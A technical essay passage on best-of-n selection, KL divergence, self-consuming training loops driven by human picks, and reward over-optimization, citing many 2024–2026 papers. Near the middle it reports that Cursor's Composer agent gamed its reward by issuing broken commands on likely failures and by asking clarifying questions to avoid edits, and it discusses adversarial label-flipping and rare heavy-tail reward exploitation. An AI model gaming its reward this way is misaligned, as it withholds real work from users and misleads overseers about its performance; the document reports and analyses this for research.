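If a model fails a problem with probability f on each draft, a small improvement in single-draft accuracy raises the chance that at least one of n drafts is correct by n · fⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With 32 drafts, the multiplier is about 12 for a problem the model fails 97% of the time and practically zero for one it fails half the time, so training concentrates on hard problems.

It also rewards variety. Suppose there are two ways to solve a type of math problem. The first works on 60% of the problems and the second on the other 40%, and nobody can tell in advance which one a problem needs. A model with a single attempt should always use the first method, which makes it right 60% of the time. Four attempts and a perfect checker don't improve that model's score, because all four drafts use the same method. The best model for four attempts uses the first method 53% of the time. It is right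 on only 51% of single attempts, but at least one of its four drafts is right 94% of the time.

The same example shows a limit of distillation. If the base model uses each method half the time, best-of-32 is right almost always, and on each problem its picks diverge from the base model by 0.69 nats. A model trained on the picks can't know which method the next problem needs:

- With the forward divergence, it learns to use the first method 60% of the time. It is right on 52% of problems and only 0.02 nats from the base model.
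- With the backward divergence, it uses the first method 99% of the time. It is right on 60% of problems and 0.63 nats from the base model.

The second model performs as well as a single attempt allows, and it lost nothing useful when its outputs became less varied. As with WebGPT's 64 searches, the rest of the benefit came from checking the drafts.

On competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, Chow and colleagues' training raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 drafts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. Before training, the chooser picked a correct answer less than half the time when one was available, so a better chooser could have raised accuracy far more than the training did. They also found that, without any training, hard problems needed both more drafts and a higher sampling temperature,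 which makes drafts more varied, while a few drafts at a low temperature were enough for easy problems.

Dai and Du's tutorial, published in November 2026, compares distillation with training a proposer. One round of distillation can at most make a single sample as good as best-of-n from the base model, and further gains require more rounds. Training a proposer improves the drafts while n stays the same, but the service must still generate n drafts and run a chooser on every request. A distilled model can also serve as a proposer, though if its outputs are concentrated on a few solutions, extra drafts will rarely contain anything new.

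If a service still selects among drafts, the generator's divergence does not include the effect of that selection. The 53/47 model in the example is only 0.002 nats from its base model, but the answers its users receive diverge by 0.47 nats on average.

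## Repeated human choice and retraining, 2024 to 2026

Midjourney, an image generator, answers each prompt with four images, and the user can ask for a larger copy of one of them. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only images that users enlarged, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Anyone who trains a generator on JourneyDB is therefore training it on images that users picked from sets of four. If users then choose among the new generator's images, and their picks enter the next dataset, the cycle repeats in what researchers call a self-consuming loop.

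The people who choose may not be typical. The documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, an earlier dataset of generated images that people judged, warns that its contributors came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies. Ferbach and colleagues expect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

### How a round of choices changes the model

Ferbach and colleagues describe the user with the Luce choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to any number:

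probability of picking yᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(yₙ))]

An image whose reward is one point above that of three equal rivals wins 48% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if all four rewards were equal. Soft best-of-n uses the same formula with β = 1, but the randomness here represents people's inconsistency rather than a developer's deliberate choice.

If training reproduces the picks exactly, each round multiplies an image's probability by a curation factor:

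factor(y) = average of n · exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y₂)) + … + exp(r(yₙ))]

The average is over the rivals y₂ to yₙ, drawn independently from the current model. The factor is at most n for any way of choosing among n drafts. Midjourney offers four drafts, so one round of choices can make an image at most four times as common.

As the number of options grows, the distribution of picks approaches the tilted distribution with β = 1, as in soft best-of-n. Each further round weights the outputs by exp(r) again, so after t rounds the model's output distribution is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. A company that only collects picks and retrains, with no reward model or KL penalty, therefore ends up with the same distribution that KL-regularized training would produce with a penalty that weakens each round.

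In the same limit, a round raises the average of exp(r) by its variance divided by its current average. For any number of options, if rewards can't exceed r_max, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

[(n − 1)/n] · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max)

Choosing helps most when the outputs differ a lot in quality. Since the average reward can't rise forever, the variance in reward has to shrink to zero. If the base model sometimes produces outputs with the maximum reward, repeated choice and retraining converges to those outputs alone, in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

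The divergence of that end state is ln(1/ε), where ε is the base model's probability of producing a top-scoring output. Under the Luce rule, noise in people's choices affects how fast the loop reaches the end state but not the end state itself, which is also the same whether people choose from two options or fifty. In the two-output example with a reward gap of one point and very many options, A's share is 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three, and the divergence approaches 0.69 nats. A perfectly consistent chooser would reach the end state in one round.

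### What inconsistency does to the divergence

The chooser's consistency matters a great deal before the loop reaches its end. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a Luce chooser picks the better of two random outputs nearly three times in four, about as often as RAFT's reward model agreed with people.

With unlimited options, one round multiplies the normal curve by exp(r), which moves its mean from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence is half the square of the shift, or 0.5 nats. The divergence is smaller with fewer options, because soft best-of-n never moves further from the base model than the tilted distribution.

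| Options shown | Luce chooser, in nats | Perfectly consistent chooser, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 64 | below 0.5 | 3.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | no limit |

A Luce chooser with four images moves the model about as far as a consistent chooser with two. The limit arises because a Luce chooser in effect adds an independent random error to each reward and keeps the image with the highest total. In this example the errors have a standard deviation of 1.28, larger than that of the rewards. With 64 images, much of the winner's total usually comes from a large positive error, and adding more images mostly adds more chances for such an error.

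The limit is higher when the differences in quality are larger compared with the noise.

After t rounds with a noisy chooser and unlimited options, the mean is t and the divergence from the base model is t²/2, or 2 nats after two rounds, 8 after four and 50 after ten. Each round is only 0.5 nats from the one before. A consistent chooser with 64 options reaches 7.3 nats after two rounds, 15.6 after four and 40.6 after ten. The noisy chooser has moved the model further by round ten only because its options are unlimited. If every chooser has 64 options, none can move the model further than the consistent one.

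A model 8 nats from its base could therefore have learned from four rounds of noisy choices, or from one consistent choice among about 8,100 options. The KL divergence depends on n, the consistency of the choices, and the number of rounds. A noisy chooser makes less use of the available options, but with very many of them, the Luce chooser's picks still gain as much reward as their divergence allows.

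Normally distributed rewards have no maximum, so in this example the variance never vanishes and the mean rises by one point per round forever. Real rewards presumably have a maximum, and a real model would eventually run out of better outputs.

### Simulated choosers on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures. In each round, the current model produced 50,000 images, and simulated Luce choices narrowed these to 2,500, which became the new training data. A classifier supplied the rewards, so no people took part.

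In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to producing only airplanes. Such a model has a KL divergence of at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from one that produces all ten classes equally. More rounds can't raise the contribution from class proportions above 2.30 nats.

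The second experiment used the classifier's confidence in its top predicted class as the reward. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the class proportions grew increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, went up, so a team that checked only the quality of individual images could easily have missed the loss of variety.

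### Adding data that nobody picked

In a third run, Ferbach and colleagues used the same reward but trained on data that was two-thirds real photographs. The class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

Their theory gives a condition under which such mixing keeps the model close to the reference data, meaning the real data or samples from the initial model. Let s be the share of picked outputs in each round's training data. If s is below 1/n, then after any number of rounds

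KL(model ‖ reference) ≤ ln[(1 − s) / (1 − s · n)]

With four options and 10% picks, the limit is 0.41 nats. With 20% picks it is 1.39 nats, and at 25% the guarantee disappears.

The threshold depends on whether rare outputs can keep growing. Choosing can multiply a rare output's probability by up to n, and diluting the picks with reference data multiplies it by s. If s · n is below 1, the output can't keep growing. Suppose the reference produces an output once in a million times, and a chooser with four options always prefers it. If picks make up 20% of the training data, the output's probability never rises above four in a million. If they make up 50%, its probability roughly doubles each round at first and settles near 46% after about twenty rounds, with a divergence from the reference of at least 5.6 nats.

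That chooser is the worst case. In the third CIFAR-10 run, picked images made up one-third of the training data, a share that the bound covers only when people choose between two images. The run kept one image in twenty but still stayed stable.

With the 50% mix, every output still keeps at least half its reference probability, so the reverse divergence, KL(reference ‖ model), can't exceed ln 2. Reference data protects better against losing outputs than against one rare output taking over.

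### Choosers who disagree or cheat

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, added random differences in taste to the Luce rule. Without reference data the loop still converges, but a slight change in the rewards can change the outcome completely. If two outputs tie for the top reward, the generator keeps producing both, but if one is ahead by even a thousandth of a point, the generator eventually produces only that one. They also proved that the loop is stable when the share of reference data exceeds 1 − 1/n, or three-quarters for four options. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on divergence has the same threshold.

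Some people may deliberately choose badly to harm a model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied the case where a company pays people to do this on a rival's service. When they flipped a carefully selected 20% of the preference labels in a CIFAR-10 experiment, the model came to produce mainly the classes that genuine users liked least. Adding real photographs moved the model's output toward the real mix of classes but not toward what users wanted.

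In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study retraining in which the model's owner and the public take turns selecting outputs. They conclude that if both sides rate some of the same outputs highest, only those outputs survive. Otherwise, the owner's favorites survive and the public only selects among them. They also prove that when the two sides' favorites differ, no such process can at once keep both sets of favorites, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting model.

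The owner's advantage depends on how the public's picks are used in retraining. If each side's picks fully replace the previous distribution and both sides see very many options, the two curation factors multiply, and the output with the highest sum of rewards wins regardless of who chose first. For example, a compromise that both sides rate at 0.9 would beat a favorite that one side rates at 1 and the other at 0.

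Models can also learn from each other's outputs, as when one model writes captions for images and another draws images from captions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that in this setting, adding more human picks to one model's data can make that model worse for its own users. The picks change the first model's outputs, which change the second model, whose outputs then become training data for the first.

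### Preferences that follow the model

All this work assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption. It cites evidence that people's views on a topic shift when they write about it with an opinionated AI assistant.

In their model, each output has a list of features, such as how much it looks like an airplane or a cat, and the users' shared preferences are a list of weights on those features. The reward is the match between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each round has three steps:

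1. Users choose among n outputs by the Luce rule, with rewards multiplied by a sharpness τ. A larger τ means more consistent choices.
2. The developer retrains the model on a mix of picks, with share s, and reference data.
3. The users' weights move a small fraction of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

Without reference data, the loop can end with the model producing only one output, which could be any of them, and users' preferences matching it. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop settles into such a state if it starts close enough, with most of the model's probability on one output and users' preferences already near that output's features. The proof requires that no other output has the same features, because otherwise users would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

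With fixed preferences, the base model and the rewards determine which outputs survive. When preferences drift, users may end up wanting an output mainly because the model showed it to them more often early on. The KL divergence from the base model does not measure this effect. If the base model produces ten outputs equally often, collapse onto any one of them gives a divergence of 2.30 nats, whether users wanted that output from the beginning or learned to want it.

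Enough reference data leaves only one end state, which the loop reaches from any starting point. The proven condition is

s · [2 · exp(2τ) · (2 + exp(2τ)) + 4τ · exp(4τ)] < 1

For τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, this condition allows fewer than one pick in ten billion training examples. It is sufficient for stability but far from necessary, since the experiments were stable when picks made up 10% of the training examples.

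Those experiments again used CIFAR-10 and simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images, the simulated users kept 5,000, and the researchers fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps. When the model trained only on the users' picks and the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. The model shifted toward cats when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% real photographs in the training data, the classes stayed close to equal proportions in both runs. With half real photographs, airplanes leveled off at around 50%.

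These runs are better evidence for collapse than for drifting preferences. The users' weights moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still carried 82% of the weight. Users with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result. Drift had a visible effect when the weights moved 30% of the way each round. The preferences first became more even as they moved toward the model's balanced output, which slowed the collapse. They then became more concentrated again as airplanes became common.

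Training in the experiments was also much slower than the theory predicts. Under the exact formula with very many options, a single round at τ = 5 should have raised airplanes from 10% to about 94%, but the model needed many rounds to get that far. This may be partly because keeping 5,000 of 10,000 images can at most double a class's share, unless the same image counts more than once. The type of generator also mattered. A diffusion model, whose images became blurrier with each retraining, reached only 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three runs. Counting rounds would therefore overstate the effect of selection on either model.

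Wei and colleagues also propose choosing the reference data deliberately. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that photographs of these classes cost more to collect. Their method put almost all of the reference data into those four classes. With 67% picks, each class ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. With an even mix of all ten classes, all four missed the target at 50% picks, ending between 5.9% and 7.7%. The even mix met the target at 20% picks, but cost about 50% more than the designed mix.

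### Products that train on accepted suggestions

Code editors already run a loop of this kind with real users. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the feature on these decisions in 2025. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

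0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when the chance is below 25%. Cursor trains with a policy gradient, which needs fresh samples from the current model. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the improvement came from dropping unwanted suggestions, which usually adds little KL divergence.

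This differs from Midjourney's case in two ways. The user accepts or rejects a single suggestion, so there is no n to put into a formula. Each round is also a single training step rather than an attempt to reproduce the picks in full, so a dozen rounds a day don't necessarily amount to a dozen rounds of selection.

The signal is also noisy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer spends more than ten seconds reading it.

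Acceptance can be the wrong target even when the software records it correctly. GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate but, according to *The road to better completions*, realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize also for how much accepted code stays in the file, and a newer model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%. To train Copilot to suggest the next edit, GitHub used reinforcement learning with an automated grader instead of users' decisions.

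In March 2026 Cursor extended its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours, including tests that a new version must pass before release. In a comparison tested on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

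Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Both behaviors came from the rules that turned users' reactions into a reward, not from anything users had asked for.

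## What a trained generator's divergence does and does not show, 2024 to 2026

Cursor noticed Composer's second trick because it became common enough to lower the share of responses with edits. A trick a model uses once in a thousand answers is harder to spot, and it may barely change the model's KL divergence from its base model. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for some reward distributions, such rare behavior can still account for almost all of the average reward.

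### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The proof depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with financial returns. The normal distribution has a light tail. If the base model's rewards have a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small gain in average reward, but if they have a heavy tail, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

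Suppose a base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. Training then moves 0.1% of outputs to rewards above a million and keeps all other proportions the same. Outputs above a million have an average reward of two million, so the overall average rises by about 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000. The base model produces such outputs with probability 10⁻¹². Their likelihood ratio is therefore 0.001/10⁻¹² = 10⁹, and

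KL = 0.001 · ln 10⁹ + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

The divergence is even smaller further out in the tail. Moving one output in a million to rewards above 10¹² raises the average by two million and adds 0.00004 nats of divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, however, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

A trained model can diverge less than best-of-2 does and still have made some outputs a billion times as likely, because training doesn't cap how much more likely an output can become. Choosing among n drafts makes no output more than n times as likely, so matching that increase would take at least a billion drafts. Ordinary best-of-n, which improves every answer, would need about 1.3 million drafts and 13 nats of divergence to reach the same average reward.

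A KL penalty doesn't restore the cap. With a heavy-tailed reward, the tilted distribution's normalizing constant Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum and there is always a model that scores higher on it. Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-divergence models are only one family of models that score high, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

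The model would also have to find these outputs during training. A model that learns from its own samples will practically never draw an output with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it would have to reach one through milder versions or generalize from what it had learned about the reward. In the first case, developers could see the extreme rewards in the training logs. Testing the finished model is less reliable, because a sample of 100 answers would miss the rare ones 90% of the time.

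### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward a light one, the low-divergence models gain a huge proxy reward but practically no true reward. Filtering, which keeps only outputs above a proxy threshold, also fails if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, because raising the threshold eventually brings the true reward back to the base model's average. But a strict filter produces a large KL divergence, so its failure would at least coincide with a visible change in the model.

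Kwa and colleagues analyze one case in which divergence control works. If the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, and errors that average zero at every level of quality do not necessarily meet it. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes such errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then nearly all go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and very strict selection raises the true reward no more than one standard deviation above its original average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between error and true reward explains why the gold reward fell in Gao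 and colleagues' experiments.

Tests also covered real reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text then found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.02 in average reward. The tests therefore found no sign that a model could earn high reward from these reward models with little divergence, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

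If the reward is bounded, a small divergence cannot raise the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.1. But bounding the reward can distort the goal. If a trading program's reward stops rising past some profit and stops falling past some loss, the program has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

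### Other averages of the likelihood ratio

KL divergence is insensitive to these rare outputs because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the natural logarithm of a billion is only 20.7. Averaging the ratio itself, again over the new model's outputs, gives a very different result. For best-of-n without repeated drafts, this average is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 when n is large.

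| Model | KL, in nats | Average likelihood ratio | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Only the base model's top quarter | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Heavy-tail example | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, base their analysis on the average ratio, which they write as C. Their reason is that it limits how much a reward model's errors can matter. If the root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

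average size of the error on the new model's outputs ≤ ε · √C

For best-of-n, this limit grows roughly with √n. Drawing more drafts also increases the chance of getting a good one, and in their analysis the loss from missing good drafts shrinks roughly like 1/n. With the best choice of n, the worst-case loss is about ε^(2/3), where ε is the error, while the best possible method would lose only about ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.001 means a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n, at n of about 100, and 0.001 for the best method.

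Huang and colleagues get the better rate by replacing the KL penalty with one on the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C − 1)/2. The optimum is

p(y|x) = q(y|x) · max(0, [r(x, y) − λ]/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's weight now rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no output can become more than 21 times as likely. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the ratio can approach 500 million.

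Sampling from this distribution requires no training. The procedure estimates λ from a batch of drafts, then accepts each draft with a probability proportional to its weight. Since β sets the strength of selection, drawing extra drafts does no harm.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the chi-squared method using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and 8,192 drafts per question. The difference was clearest with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model and the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With a reward model five times larger, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the chi-squared method. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the chi-squared method, because the researchers tuned its β but kept n at 8,192.

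### Expected reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result in the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, because the two papers measure success and reward-model error differently. The later paper measures success by the win rate against the base model instead of the average reward, and measures the reward model's error by the share of output pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the order, so best-of-n picks the same outputs.

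The number of drafts worth drawing depends on whether a developer measures success by average reward or by win rate. Suppose one letter in a thousand is brilliant and has a true reward of 1, while all others have rewards of at most 0.01. With a perfect chooser, best-of-100 returns a brilliant letter 9.5% of the time, so its average reward is only about 0.1, but its win rate against the base model is already 99%. A developer who cares about win rate can therefore stop at 100 drafts, while one who cares about average reward has a reason to draw thousands, which also makes it more likely that one of the reward model's rare mistakes will determine which letter is chosen.

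Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proof against best-of-n relies on rare, high-reward outputs, which hardly affect the win rate. Under both analyses, well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when rewards are only 0 or 1. Sriraman and Block also show that the chi-squared method can be worse than their own by an arbitrarily large factor when the goal is win rate.

Their guarantee requires a very accurate reward model, because the loss in win rate can be about n times the share of pairs that the model misorders. RAFT's reward model disagreed with about a quarter of human choices. At that error rate, the bound on the loss reaches 1, the full range of the win rate, at n = 4. Some of those disagreements must come from people's own inconsistency, but the guarantee would still be weak for large n.

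Best-of-n still over-optimizes when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose a penalty. They choose a limit M and penalize any probability the model gives an output beyond M times its base probability. If the penalty is as large as the highest possible reward, exceeding the limit never improves the objective. The optimum is then the base model restricted to its top 1/M of outputs by proxy reward, with a KL divergence of ln M. This is Hilton and Gao's filter with a threshold on the reward.

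To approximate it, a service can draw N drafts and return a random one from the best N/M. With N = 4,000 and M = 4, it picks at random from the best 1,000 drafts. The divergence is about 1.39 nats, although a choice among 4,000 drafts could produce up to 7.29. N sets how much computation the service uses, and M sets how strongly it selects.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the penalty for each prompt, using a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and unlike Kwa and colleagues, they use "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to 1. In their model, the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 5, 40% of outputs score above 0.99, and with κ = 0.2, only one in ten billion does. They recommend caution in the first case, where they expect a reward model's top scores to be unreliable, and something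 closer to best-of-n in the second. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, the adaptive method did better than fixed strategies across a range of models.

### Divergence beyond what selection requires

Training can also move a model far from its starting point without improving its answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied this with a small task in which a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

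Suppose the network initially gives each even digit a probability of 18% for this picture and the odd digits 10% in total. Keeping only its correct answers raises each even digit to 20%, and the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. If the training label for every even digit is instead "8", the network learns to output 8 every time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats. Both networks are always correct, but the second has 16 times the divergence of the first.

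For any model p whose outputs all pass a filter, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = ln(1/Z(x)) + KL(p ‖ s)

As before, Z(x) is the base model's pass rate and s is the distribution of its passing outputs. The first part is the minimum from Hilton and Gao's rule. The second part comes from preferring some passing outputs to others, and in the example it is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. That preference might come from a chooser who actually likes the digit 8 or from an arbitrary labeling convention, and the divergence is the same either way.

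Shenfeld and colleagues examined how the extra divergence affects other skills. Their network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of this it forgot while learning the parity task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on arbitrary correct labels. Forgetting followed the same curve for both methods when plotted against KL. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from this task. The usual KL, weighted by the new model's outputs, predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while the size of the change in the network's weights reached at most 0.58.

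The same pattern appeared when a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, was trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, although the R² was only 0.71. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty moved the model less than supervised training did and preserved more of its other abilities.

Reinforcement learning may have diverged less because it also learns from wrong answers, so the researchers tested a version that trains only on correct ones. This version, expert iteration with new samples at every step, behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that did learn from wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised training. The divergence stayed small because the training samples came from the current model. On the parity task, supervised training did even better when the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the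 base model's own answers and trained on those.

In these experiments, KL was a good predictor of what the model lost but not of what it had learned. The largest language model tested had 3 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

### Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains models to write long chains of reasoning and drops the penalty on divergence from the base model. It argues that such a model may have to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. There is also no reward model whose errors the penalty could limit, because the reward is simply 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

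Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek had earlier trained the same base model to 47% in twice as many steps. The paper adds its other techniques one at a time, raising the score from 30% to 50%, but no run isolates the effect of dropping the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for even longer outputs, also dropped it.

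Reasoning models can have a very large divergence because their answers are long. DAPO allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. If training changes the choice of each token by an average of 0.01 nats, a 10,000-token answer diverges by 100 nats. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% requires only 1.6 nats. Most of a reasoning model's divergence could therefore come from changes in wording, layout and length. Some of those changes may help the model reach the answer, but we can't tell which ones from the total.

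These methods still limit how much the model can change in each training step. DAPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability is 28% above its value in the model that generated the sample. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also penalizes divergence from the model that generated the samples. Its method, DRPO, adjusts the penalty according to how much better or worse than average an answer was, and it beat a plain KL penalty in all six of the paper's experiments. These limits control how fast a model changes, but over thousands of steps it can still end up any distance from the base model.

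### What the base model could already do

A large divergence might also mean that training has taught the model something new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base and trained models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

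The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, the researchers found at least one attempt with correct reasoning. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible.

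Training can raise a model's average success rate and still make it less likely to solve some problems. For example, it might raise the share of attempts that solve one problem from 10% to 90% but lower the share that solve another from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 61% |

The improvement on the first problem requires a divergence of at least 1.76 nats, while the loss on the second can occur with a divergence of only 0.007 nats.

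Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on competition problems. The trained models' scores with one attempt were 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A perfect checker choosing among the base model's 256 drafts would therefore have done far better than any trained model did with one. As with AlphaGo Zero and RAFT, training captured only part of the improvement available from selection.

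On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own most predictable answers. The divergence can still be large if the trained model has become much less varied. Suppose its answers are 1,000 tokens long, with an average surprisal of 0.2 nats per token under the base model and 0.1 under the trained model itself. The divergence is then 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 100 nats, although every answer is typical of the base model.

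Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but it didn't preserve the variety. Accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same, while the share of problems solved within 128 attempts fell well below that of the model trained without the penalty. They tested only this coefficient, so a larger one might have a different effect.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the supposed limit set by its base model. Part of the disagreement comes from the test. A thousand attempts will rarely turn up a solution that the base model writes once in a million, but twenty perfect rounds of best-of-2 would make that solution common, because likelihood ratios multiply from round to round. Someone who sampled the base model only a thousand times would conclude that the trained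 model had learned something new. Yue and colleagues also found that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning surpassed their base models at every k, and they left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would do the same.

### Selection per answer and information from the chooser

How strongly a model selects is also different from how much it has learned about the people who made the choices. Suppose the company in the letter example records 10,000 picks, each from four drafts. A pick among four carries at most 2 bits of information, so the whole set carries at most 20,000 bits about what the customers like, which is 2,500 bytes, or roughly one page of plain text.

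The real amount of information is smaller, because a pick that anyone could have predicted adds none and inconsistent picks add little. If a chooser keeps the best, second, third and worst of four drafts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, each pick carries at most 0.15 bits about the chooser's ranking, or about 1,500 bits for 10,000 picks.

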